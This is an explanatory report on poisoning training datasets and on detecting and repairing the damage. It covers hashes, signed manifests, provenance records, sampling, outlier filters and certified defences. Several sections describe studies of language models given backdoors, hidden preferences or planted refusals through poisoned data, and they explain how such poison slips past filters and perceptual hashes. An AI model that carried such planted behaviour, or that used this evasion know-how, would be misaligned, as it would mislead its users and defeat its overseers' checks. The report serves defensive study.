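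After cleaning a dataset, its owner has to decide what to do about models already trained on it. Retraining a small image classifier costs almost nothing. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' backdoor study had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens, which comes to 2 × 10²² operations. Assuming a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, retraining that model would take about 14,000 chip-hours and cost $28,000. A model that needs a thousand times as much computing would cost $28 million. Staff and testing would add to these costs.

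The benefit of paying to correct a dataset depends on how bad the data were. Bernhardt and colleagues trained a classifier on images with 30% of the labels wrong, and it scored 64.1%, compared with 73.6% for one trained on clean labels. After they relabelled about a third of the images and retrained it, it scored between 68.3% and 70.9%, depending on how they had chosen which images to relabel. The corrections therefore recovered between 44% and 72% of the loss.

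If 100 records in a million are bad, retraining on corrected data would usually make no measurable difference to the model's overall quality. It is often sensible to correct the data and wait for the next planned training run, which adds almost no cost. An owner can't wait if the bad records concern something like drug doses. Even then, filtering the model's answers may be quicker than retraining. The New York University team built a filter of this kind to catch medical misinformation.

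The cost of delay is the hardest to estimate. The Linux review held up one university's contributions for a few weeks, while LAION-5B was unavailable for more than eight months. People who planned to use a free dataset during that time don't charge its owner for the delay, and some of them will have switched permanently to another dataset.

### When repair costs less than the attack

In the worked example, an intruder with access might need an hour to change 100 birth years, and the owner needs 106 hours to find 95 of them. This fits the imbalance between attackers and defenders that Hershkovitz describes, but the ratio of the owner's time to the intruder's depends heavily on what the owner kept.

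If an edit log shows that one account made all 100 changes, checking them takes about an hour. If the owner has a trustworthy older copy, software can list every row that differs from it. If colleagues have made 5,000 legitimate edits since that copy was made, checking all 5,100 differences takes about 54 hours, half as long as before, and catches all 100 bad records. A downloader that checks published hashes would reject the pictures swapped in through Carlini and colleagues' $60 attack without human help.

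The attacker's effort and risk are also easy to underestimate. The price of the poison doesn't include the work of getting it into the dataset, and many attempts fail, as most of the early attacks on spam filters did. The Minnesota researchers had to withdraw their paper, and their university lost its standing with the kernel's maintainers. An anonymous saboteur would have avoided both consequences.

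Attackers have the advantage when the owner has no log, no older copy and no quick way to check a value. They can also repeat the attack, and each new alarm, true or false, could take the owner another hundred hours to investigate. An owner who keeps a protected list of records that have passed a check can skip any that haven't changed since, so later alarms should take less time.

### Where the popular cost figures come from

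Business articles give several much larger figures for the cost of bad data. The best known is $3.1 trillion a year in the United States. People who repeat it often cite Thomas Redman's 2016 article in *Harvard Business Review*, which credits the number to IBM. The figure is not credible evidence, because IBM had printed it on an infographic about big data without showing a calculation, and it would have been about a sixth of the country's economic output in 2016.

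According to the "1-10-100 rule", preventing an error costs $1, correcting it costs $10 and leaving it alone costs $100. The rule comes from books on quality management in the early 1990s and is usually credited to George Labovitz and Yu Sang Chang. The round numbers illustrate the reasonable idea that early correction is cheaper, but they are unsuitable for calculating the cost of repairing a dataset. In the worked example, leaving a wrong birth year alone might cost nothing, while finding it takes more than an hour of checking.

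A third popular figure, an average loss of $15 million a year per organisation, comes from Gartner, a research and consulting firm. This one is at least based on a survey, but it averages what organisations believe they lose, so it may reflect how worried managers are. It can't be used to estimate the damage from an attack, because it covers every kind of error in every kind of data.

An owner who wants a usable estimate could pick 200 records at random, time how long it takes to check them properly, and multiply.

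## How well checksums and signatures detect altered data

In the worked example, a trustworthy older copy halved the repair work. But an intruder who can alter a table may also be able to alter its backups, so the owner needs a way to show that a copy is unaltered. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures provide one. They also let people who download a dataset check that they received what its publisher released.

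### Hashing, listing, signing and checking

The full procedure has four steps:

1. The publisher runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters.
2. The publisher lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. A user checks the signature with the publisher's public key, computes every file's hash again and compares the results with the manifest.

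Users should repeat the fourth step just before training, because somebody could alter the files on the user's own disks after the download.

An attacker who can replace a file on a server can usually replace the list of hashes next to it, but can't sign the new list without the secret key. This protection fails if someone steals the key. It also doesn't stop an attacker from passing off an older version, which still has a valid signature, as the current one. Users can notice this only if they know which version to expect.

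### Accidents and attackers

The simplest checksum adds up the digits. Both 1957 and 1975 add up to 22, so it would miss even an accidental swap of two digits. Most checksums used in practice also depend on the order of the digits. A common one, CRC-32, has about four billion possible values, so a random error from a faulty disk has roughly one chance in four billion of going unnoticed.

An attacker can change a birth year in a dataset and keep the same CRC-32 checksum by adjusting a few characters elsewhere, such as in a comments column. This works because the CRC-32 formula is public and easy to run backwards. There is no publicly known practical way to do this with SHA-256.

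MD5, an older cryptographic hash, detects some deliberate changes but not others. Researchers have been able to make two different files with the same MD5 hash since 2004, but the attacker has to prepare both files. A contributor could therefore submit a harmless file and later swap it for another with the same hash, but an intruder could not use this method to alter a file that somebody else has already hashed. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes MD5 as still widely used because it is faster, with many toolkits storing both MD5 and a newer hash. Either is good enough for detecting decay on old disks.

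### A Merkle tree with four files

A manifest of 32-byte hashes for five billion pictures would take up 160 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, combines all the hashes into a single short code.

Suppose a dataset has four files, A, B, C and D. The publisher hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs:

- AB = hash of (A's hash followed by B's hash)
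- CD = hash of (C's hash followed by D's hash)
- root = hash of (AB followed by CD)

The publisher needs to sign only the root. If somebody alters file C, then C's hash, CD and the root all change. An owner who kept the original tree can find the altered file by comparing the two trees from the top down. The roots differ, but AB matches, so A and B are unchanged. CD differs, and of the two hashes below it, only C's has changed. This saves little work with four files, but finding a single change among a million files takes only about 40 comparisons.

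A user can also use the tree to prove that one file belongs to a large set. A user who has only file C needs two hashes from the publisher, D's hash and AB. The user hashes C, combines that with D's hash to get CD, and combines CD with AB to get the root. If this root matches the signed one, C was in the dataset. For five billion pictures, the proof needs 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. This would suit the many people who download only part of a billion-image list.

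*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that recognises vehicles by their sound, proposes protecting training data with signed Merkle trees. Hugging Face, the data-sharing site, already uses a related structure to retrieve files efficiently and avoid storing the same data twice, according to its *MDB Shard File Format Specification*.

### Logs that can only grow

A dataset that changes every day needs a new manifest every day, and an insider who holds the signing key could replace an old one. An append-only log makes this detectable because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody rewrites Tuesday's entry, the hash of every later entry changes too. Anyone outside the organisation who recorded Friday's hash can prove that the log has changed. If nobody outside has recorded it, the insider can rebuild the log unnoticed.

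Web browsers already rely on public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Carlini and colleagues suggest the same for datasets, because their defence against split-view poisoning assumes that the maintainer is honest. With a public log, users could confirm that a maintainer gave everyone the same links, captions and hashes, but they would still have to judge whether the captions were true.

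### The million-record table before and after signing

Suppose the owner of the million-record table signs a manifest on 1 March, and an intruder changes 100 birth years on 15 March. At the next check, the table no longer matches the hash in the manifest. A single hash for the whole file can't show which rows changed, but if the owner hashed each row separately, which takes 32 megabytes of storage, comparing the hashes identifies the changed rows.

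That list also includes rows that colleagues edited for good reasons, such as the 5,000 that raised the repair time to 54 hours in the earlier example. If colleagues sign their edits, software can exclude the signed rows, leaving 100 unsigned changes that take about an hour to check. Signatures help less if the intruder uses a colleague's account and key, because the owner then has to recheck everything that colleague signed.

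If the intruder changed the birth years on 15 February, two weeks before the owner signed the manifest, the manifest contains the hash of the corrupted table and every later check succeeds. Checks also succeed for records that were already false when they were collected.

In this second case the manifest can slow down the repair. Once the owner corrects the table, it no longer matches the manifest of 1 March, and anyone who insists on the signed version keeps the errors until they receive a new manifest. But the old manifest is still evidence that the tampering happened before 1 March, so the owner knows to look for a clean copy from before that date. An owner who signs and keeps a copy every month can find the first one in which a given person's birth year is 1975.

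### Hashes that nobody checked

Most of the popular download scripts for the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub ignored the published hashes. Only two scripts could check them. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig's users had to run a separate program. Carlini and colleagues point out that LAION-5B's hashes covered the text of each link and caption but not the picture itself, so they could not reveal that a picture had been swapped.

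The check rejects a lot of good data, which gives users a practical reason to skip it. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018, and in 2023 they tried to download the same 3.3 million pictures again. About 2.9 million were still online, but 1.8 million of those (62%) no longer matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on matching hashes would have kept only 1.1 million pictures, a third of the dataset. The team had searched CC-3M for real attacks and found none, so almost all of the mismatches were probably false alarms.

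Mismatches were also common in the two face collections, affecting 52% of the surviving pictures in PubFig and 29% in FaceScrub. To test whether the changed pictures were still usable, the researchers trained a classifier on the unchanged ones. It identified the right person in 88% of FaceScrub's changed pictures but only 47% of PubFig's. Some sites had replaced the photograph with a placeholder or put a watermark over the face. Others had only resized it, but resizing can also spoil a record, because these datasets mark each face by its pixel position in the original picture.

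Websites often alter pictures automatically. In *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020), researchers uploaded test pictures to seven social networks, downloaded them again and compared the hashes. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Telegram had changed every picture, while Flickr and Google+ returned the originals. Facebook and LinkedIn returned different files when the researchers posted the same picture from two profiles.

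It is less clear how quickly a new dataset stops matching its hashes. If CC-3M's pictures changed at a steady rate, about 18% would have mismatched after the first year. LAION-400M suggests a faster rate. Judged by their numerical summaries, 43% of all its pictures differed after about five months and 45% after about nine. On those figures, about half might mismatch after a year, but this is a guess. The small rise between the two dates suggests that part of the 43% is unrelated to the passage of time. For example, LAION and the researchers may have processed the pictures slightly differently.

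### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from how a picture looks, so it changes little or not at all when somebody resizes the picture. *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016) describes a simple perceptual hash called dHash. A program shrinks the picture to 9 by 8 pixels, converts it to greyscale and compares each pixel with its neighbour on the right, writing 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight rows of eight comparisons give a 64-bit code. To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their codes.

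*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports how several of these methods performed on altered copies of pictures. Most handled resizing and heavy compression well. Wavehash, the best at resizing, gave 97.9% of enlarged pictures exactly the same code as the originals, but it also matched too many unrelated pictures to be useful for most purposes. Three of the other methods did well on average but sometimes failed badly when a picture had been cropped, mirrored or given a border.

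Perceptual hashes are much weaker against an attacker. The 64 bits of dHash record only a coarse pattern of light and dark, so an attacker can change nearly everything else in the picture. Carlini and colleagues rejected perceptual hashes because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. Pictures treated with Nightshade would probably pass without any adjustment, since perceptual hashes are meant to tolerate changes that people barely notice.

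COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which let users filter out the advertisements and placeholders that appear when a website closes, but not the work of a skilled attacker. This filtering keeps most of the resized pictures that a cryptographic hash would reject, so it may be a reasonable choice for someone who mainly worries about dead links and crude vandalism.

### The May 2025 guidance

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025, gives official advice on these measures. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

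For datasets made of links, the agencies recommend that publishers attach a cryptographic hash to every item and that downloaders discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also recommend that publishers collect the data again from time to time and remove or flag anything that has changed.

For data that an organisation stores itself, the agencies recommend signing the original version and having each person sign the changes they make, using signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. They also recommend keeping the data in a signed, append-only database, where even a cropped or resized picture becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should abort the training and audit the whole database.

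This advice would work well against tampering after signing. For earlier tampering, the agencies can only ask organisations to verify data "as much as possible" before signing, and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised. They concede that prescribing precise methods for filtering web-scale data is impractical, and that crawled web pages have no original version to hash.

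Following two of the recommendations could waste data or time. A user of CC-3M who discarded every mismatched record would have lost two thirds of the dataset. And if one altered record is enough to stop a training run and start a full audit, an intruder can waste the owner's time by altering just one. Hashing each record separately, or keeping a Merkle tree, would limit this damage because auditors could go straight to the record that changed.

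### What formats and hosts do in 2026

Croissant is a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, published by the industry group MLCommons. Version 1.1, described in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), has an optional field for each file's SHA-256 hash. MLCommons strongly recommends using the field for datasets with fixed versions but advises against it for files that are still changing. In its example dataset of share prices, the files for past years have hashes, and the file for the current year has none until the year is over.

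Some of the SHA-256 hashes in the specification's examples can't be right. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64 characters, but several of these have 32, the length of an MD5 hash, and one has 40. Another is just the word "sha256". The examples are only illustrations, but software that checked these hashes would reject the files.

Hugging Face automatically generates Croissant descriptions for the datasets it can convert to a standard file type. In December 2024, the hash field of the sample description in Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata* contained a link to a GitHub discussion instead of a hash. The company may have fixed this since.

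Amazon's storage service S3 keeps a SHA-256 hash only if the uploader supplied one, according to AWS's *Checksum*. For large files uploaded in parts, the stored value may combine the parts' checksums. A user who hashes the whole file could then get a different value even though the data hasn't changed.

Some small projects are more careful. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs for training software to spot dog droppings, is available through networks that compute a dataset's address from its contents. Changing a single bit changes the address, so a researcher who cites the address records exactly which version they used.

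Signing is further along for models than for datasets. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA reports in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Google's data-science site Kaggle had also adopted the format by July 2025, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

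Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future extension of its work on model signing. A few months later, speakers at a scientific computing conference presented a way to do it, summarised in SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025). The step is technically small, because a program that can hash and sign a folder of model files can do the same with a folder of data. But the October 2025 release of the signing software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

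A signature on a model doesn't protect its users from poisoned training data. If somebody alters the data before training, the publisher signs a model that has already learned from the altered version, just as the table's owner signed the wrong birth years on 1 March. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, Sharif suggests signing a statement at every stage from the training data to the model's answers, with each statement referring to the one before. Users could then trace an answer back to a particular version of the data. The proposal is one person's draft and not yet a standard.

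## What provenance records and content audits find and miss

A signature can show that nobody has altered a table since its owner signed it, but not whether the table already contained errors. To find those, the owner needs to know where to look and how to recognise a wrong record.

### From one bad record to its supplier

A useful provenance record for a single birth year might read: "County register 14, received 3 March; typed by clerk 7; date format converted by software on 5 March."

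Suppose the million-record table combines 2,000 records from each of 500 suppliers, and all 100 bad records came from one supplier. Once somebody finds a bad record, the owner can look up its supplier and review only that supplier's 2,000 records. At the 37.87 seconds per check measured in the KITTI study, this takes about 21 hours, compared with about 10,500 hours for the whole table.

One bad record is weak evidence against a supplier, because every supplier makes mistakes, but a second from the same supplier is much stronger. If errors fell evenly across the 500 suppliers, the second bad record would have only a one in 500 chance of coming from the same supplier as the first.

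If the bad records come from dozens of suppliers but all went through the same version of the conversion software, the likely cause is a bug in that software. The recorded times can also narrow the search. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an early cleaning method based on the assumption that an attack would show up only in short stretches of a long collection period.

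An attacker can evade all of these checks by spreading the edits over a year, or by opening 100 accounts and changing one record with each. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners also warns that an attacker may alter the metadata.

Standard provenance formats mostly describe whole datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists the fields in SPDX 3.0, a standard for documenting the parts of software and AI systems. The fields cover who originated a dataset, how it was collected and processed, and when it was built and released. These details would help an owner who has merged ten datasets decide which one to suspect, but not which rows. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) proposes records that software can search and that developers can simply join when they merge datasets. This matters because descriptions written for human readers are easily lost as larger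 collections keep absorbing smaller ones.

### What dataset makers write down

Several teams have checked how much of this information exists. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), a study that first appeared in 2023, covers 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public sites. The team recorded which facts each dataset's download page contained.

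| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Method of collection | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning or labelling procedure | 39% |
| Updates to the dataset | 38% |
| Dates of collection | 19% |
| People who collected the data | 8% |
| List of known errors | 0% |
| Treatment of older versions | 0% |

Some of the missing facts may be in research papers, which the team deliberately left out. But the zeros are a problem for anyone repairing a dataset. Without a list of known errors, each user has to find the same bad records again. Users also can't count on finding a clean earlier version if the dataset has no policy on old versions.

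The design of the site made a large difference to what was documented. All 25 datasets from Hugging Face had information about updates, while none of the 50 from OpenML and the UCI repository did. A site can probably collect more provenance information from its users by adding a field for it.

Popular datasets have better documentation. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A newly uploaded, poisoned copy of a well-known dataset would therefore look no worse documented than most other datasets with no downloads. Provenance is also among the parts that people skip most. In a sample of 321 descriptions, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*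 (2023) found that 17% had at least partial content about the dataset's creation, compared with 67% for its structure.

Records of who made each label are rarer still, even in medicine. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known collections of medical images on provenance, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5. Three had no information about who made individual annotations or when. The fourth, a set of lung scans, hides the identities of the doctors who read them. Privacy is a fair reason to leave out names, but a consistent code for each doctor would also protect privacy and would let an auditor find everything that doctor had labelled. *VIDS* proposes its own standard, and low scores support its case, though it says that no standard required this documentation when the four collections came out.

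Datasets become harder to trace once they are used to train models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 152,246 models on Hugging Face: those with at least one "like" and the models they came from. Only 39,942, about 26%, could be linked to a training dataset. About a fifth of the dataset names in the models' descriptions didn't match any dataset the researchers could find. If a popular dataset were corrupt, its owner would have no way to warn most of the people whose models were trained on it.

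### Origin is not truth

Content credentials are signed provenance records attached to a picture or video. They can show who made it, with what tool, and what edits followed. The NSA guidance recommends them but quotes a warning that they don't let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

Data with valid credentials can still be wrong. For example, a photograph of a husky may be labelled "malamute", or a state broadcaster may sign its own propaganda. The credentials do identify who is responsible for the data, and they make it possible to find everything else from the same source.

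Crawled web pages usually have no such notes, so the agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This works only if the websites are independent, unlike the security companies that copied Kaspersky's false labels. The rule would also exclude every genuine picture that appears on only one site.

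### How many records to sample

An owner with no useful provenance can check a random sample. The chance of finding at least one bad record in n draws follows the same formula as the risk of using one:

1 − (1 − ε)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by ε, the share of bad records.

| Poison rate | Bad records in a million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
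| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

A sample of 300 with no errors is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the records are bad, but a million-record table could still contain thousands of bad records. If a table that size had only 100, a sample of 300 would miss them all 97% of the time. These figures assume that the checker recognises every bad record in the sample. A checker who misses half of them needs a sample twice as large to provide the same evidence.

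Checking 30,000 records takes about 316 hours at the KITTI rate and finds, on average, three of the 100 bad records. The owner then knows that the table has a problem and roughly how big it is, but not where the other 97 are. If provenance records show that all three came from one of 500 suppliers, the owner knows to review that supplier's other records next.

Sampling by group takes fewer checks when the owner can guess what an attacker would target. In the earlier example of a town with 100 bad records among 400 residents, about ten checks would be enough.

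Random sampling is slow, but an attacker can't keep a record out of the sample by making it look normal, which can get it past any kind of screening software.

### Outlier tests

The simplest screening programs look for unusual records. To screen emails labelled as spam or legitimate, a program might do the following:

1. Turn each email into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs.
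2. Work out what is typical for each label.
3. Score every email by how far it is from typical.
4. Discard the highest-scoring 5% under each label and train on the rest.

Koh and colleagues tested five versions of this, which differ in how they define "unusual":

- The record is far from the average of all records with the same label.
- It is far from that average in the one direction that separates the two labels.
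- It is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour.
- Its features combine in a way that the main patterns in the data don't explain.
- A model trained on all the data fits it badly.

They then designed poison to pass all five tests, added it to four datasets at 3% of the number of clean records, and trained simple linear classifiers on the records each test let through. The last column of the table gives the classifier's error under the test that protected it best.

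| Dataset | Clean training records | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (digits 1 and 7) | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

The Enron experiment included about 124 poisoned emails. Each test discarded about 213 emails, enough to include all the poisoned ones, but most of the emails it discarded were good.

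The poison went undetected for two reasons. Some tests compare a record with those around it, and poisoned records that sit close together make each other look normal. A model also fits such a group easily, because a fit that works for one record works for the others. Other tests compare records with an average, which 3% of the data can hardly move. The poison passes these tests if it stays just inside the cutoff.

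The earlier theory, in which a malicious share of 3% could force an error of only about 3%, applies to the best possible learner. The larger damage here therefore need not contradict it. Koh and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible would suffer at most about 3% extra error, at least on its training data. Real classifiers minimise a smoother measure that penalises big mistakes heavily, so a few extreme records can greatly change what they learn.

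The experiment favored the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. When the defender used a different training method, the fifth test became much more effective. Some of the poisoned emails might have looked absurd to a person, since the attack chose word counts without having to form sentences. The same five tests stopped older attacks, which were designed without filters in mind. Outlier tests are worth running because they stop careless attackers, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't poisoned the data.

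### Checking against trusted records or a confident model

Another approach starts with a small set of records that people have verified. A program trains a model on this trusted set, adds one new record, trains again, and rejects the record if the model gets noticeably worse on trusted data. Nelson and colleagues proposed this after their attack on SpamBayes, in which each poisoned message was so long that a single one could visibly harm the filter.

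The method should work less well when each record does only a little damage. In the Enron experiment, 124 emails raised the error by about 21 percentage points, an average of 0.17 points each, which is fewer than two of the 1,035 test emails. Using a smaller trusted set makes the effect of each record larger, but that includes harmless records that are unusual. The method also requires one round of training per record, which would take too much computation for a large language model.

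Koh and colleagues call it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough to defend against poisoning. An owner with a large trusted set could train on that alone. If an attacker gets even a few records into the trusted set, the defence works against the owner.

Owners without any trusted records can still look for wrong labels by using a model's predictions. They split the dataset into five parts, train a model on four and have it predict the labels in the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every record's label is predicted by a model that wasn't trained on it. People then check each label that differs from a confident prediction.

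The related ranking method of Bernhardt and colleagues picked out honest mistakes in pictures well, but the object detectors used on KITTI missed at least a fifth of the errors. Neither team planted errors meant to evade the check, as an attacker could by making the same change consistently. The method also cannot find wrong birth years, because no model can predict a birth year from a name and address.

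### Tracing a bad answer back

After a model gives a bad answer, an owner can try to find the training records responsible. The usual tool is an influence score, which estimates how much the model's loss on that answer would change if one record counted slightly more in training. Calculating this exactly would mean retraining the model for every record, so programs instead compare the direction each record pushed the model's parameters with the direction that makes the bad answer more likely. They then rank the records by score, and people check the highest-ranked ones.

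*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested this on models that summarise documents. The poisoned records trained them, for example, to write negative summaries of positive documents. The top 20% of the ranking contained 87% to 89% of the poisoned records, and the top 10% contained 71% to 73%. Extending the list to the top half tripled the false alarms.

*f-INE* (2025) reports weaker results on instructions that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Its method ranked just over 60% of the poisoned instructions in the top 20%, compared with 44% for an earlier method. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), researchers used standard influence scores to look for the sources of toxic language that nobody had planted. Removing up to 10% of the training data and retraining a small model reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The researchers give this result as their reason for developing a better method.

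These results would help the owner of the million-record table only modestly. If the top 20% of records held 88% of the bad ones, the owner would have to check 200,000 records to find 88 bad ones. Knowing the supplier would have reduced the search to 2,000 records. Tracing also can't start until somebody notices a bad answer, and a poisoned dataset that nobody suspects may not produce one.

### Filters on language-model data

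Simple filters catch crude poison in text too. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to hide its poison, and a standard program for rating text quality classified all of it as low quality.

Content audits can miss poison that reads like ordinary text. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model reveal private training data, with 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises. They tried three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of the configurations they tested found none of the poisoned examples.

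Removing the records that a model fits worst failed in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), where the poison taught a model to refuse certain requests. The dataset had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the worst-fitting half removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have, along with thousands of good examples. The model fit the poison easily because a refusal is easier to learn than a full answer.

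The most thorough recent test of content audits is *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model with a hidden preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject of that preference. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

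They tried 11 defences. The table shows how much was flagged by two of them: a program that looks for unusual word frequencies and a language model acting as judge. The third row covers the case where the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted.

| Data | Flagged by word frequency | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden preference, defender not informed | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
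| Hidden preference, defender informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean answers, defender not informed | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The uninformed judge flagged clean answers more often than poisoned ones, probably because the researchers had already removed everything suspicious. Filtering therefore changed little. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of test answers after the informed judge had cleaned the data, and in 50% after a random tenth of the data was removed.

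An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset would probably achieve nothing with this kind of poison. Every answer in the main datasets came from the biased model, and in a separate test the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. The realistic danger is a dataset written entirely by a model that the dataset's users shouldn't trust. A content audit would find nothing because no individual record is wrong, but users could ask about the model if a provenance record named it.

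Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and tests of the finished model. Asking the trained models directly about their favourite things revealed the simple version of the attack. A second model flagged something odd in 100% of these tests, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

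### Training that tolerates bad records

Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, and the tests on language models support that. Some researchers have therefore stopped trying to find every bad record and instead look for training methods that limit the harm. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several, including randomly varying the training examples, combining several models, and limiting how much any one record can change the model's parameters.

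Regularisation, a common setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduces the pull of any single record, but increasing it can backfire as a defence. In the Enron experiments, more regularisation generally made the classifier worse under attack when the defender filtered records by their distance from the average. Koh and colleagues explain that a more constrained model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned records, so it does worse on the clean ones.

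For text, developers can have a language model rewrite the training data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived, as one would expect, since a rewriter is supposed to preserve meaning. In the study by Draganov and colleagues, rewriting weakened the hidden preferences but didn't remove them. For example, the share of GPT-4.1's answers that named Ronald Reagan as a favourite fell from 80% to 60%.

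Later training on clean conversations may help more. Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its planted preference for one company over another after such training. Their models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%.

A small trusted set can also help at this stage. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use one to test whether a finished model is poisoned, recognise inputs that contain a trigger, or train away the unwanted behaviour. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

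### Guaranteed limits on damage

The strongest defence against an attacker who adapts to every filter is a certified defence, which provides a mathematical guarantee. One kind uses many models. The NSA guidance recommends combining distinct models because poison may affect only some of them, and strictly dividing the data among them makes it possible to prove this.

Suppose the owner of a million training records splits them into 1,000 fixed groups of 1,000, trains one model on each group and takes a majority vote of their predictions. For a certain photograph, 700 models predict "dog" and 300 predict "fox". Each bad record is in only one group, so it can change only one vote, and an attacker would need at least 200 bad records to produce a tie. If 100 records are bad, the owner can be certain that "dog" would have won anyway, without knowing which records they are. If the vote had been 530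 to 470, 30 bad records could have produced a tie, and the owner would know not to rely on the answer.

Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. The loss may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a language model trained on a thousandth of the usual text would be far worse than one trained on all of it. For a rare subject, hardly any of the groups would contain a relevant record.

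A second kind of guarantee comes from calculating the worst damage an attack could do to a given dataset. Koh and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for two of their outlier tests. It proved that, at low poison rates, the tests protect classifiers trained on the digits and, to a lesser extent, the dog and fish photographs, but it could not prove this for Enron or IMDB. When Koh and colleagues later ran their own attacks, the results followed the same pattern across the datasets, which is a good sign for the method.

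*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* examines how many labels an attacker must change to make a classifier give one chosen answer. In a collection of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands could be enough to make the classifier read a particular 0 as a 4. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on large datasets. The researchers therefore calculate a lower limit. They split the data into small parts, find the fewest changes each part would need on its own, and add these up. A classifier that gives the attacker's answer must disagree with at least that many of the original labels, so no attack can succeed with fewer changes.

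Such a limit gives an owner a figure that holds however clever the attacker is, which no filter can provide. But it applies only to linear classifiers and to changes in labels, and the figure for the handwritten 0 is not reassuring.

### The good records that filters throw away

A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of the million-record table removes 50,000 records. Even if all 100 bad records are among them, the owner loses 499 good records for each bad one removed.

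Filtering removes some kinds of good records more than others. If the table includes 300 people over the age of 100, a test for unusual birth years would probably delete them all but miss the attacker's change from 1957 to 1975. Anyone who then looked up the oldest resident would get a wrong answer. In text, the unusual records might be in a dialect or about a rare disease. A check against a small trusted set has the same weakness, because it may reject good records that don't resemble anything in the set.

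*TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for datasets that combine several kinds of data. The paper warns that removing more data from some sources than from others can change the make-up of what remains. It therefore also tests the filter on unpoisoned data to see how much would be wrongly discarded. The paper adds that removing data does not prove that its contributor meant harm.

Koh and colleagues mention, without testing it, that an attacker might place poison so that the defender's filter removes especially valuable clean records. This would suit an attacker who only wants to make the dataset less useful, because the owner would do the damage while believing they were repairing the data.

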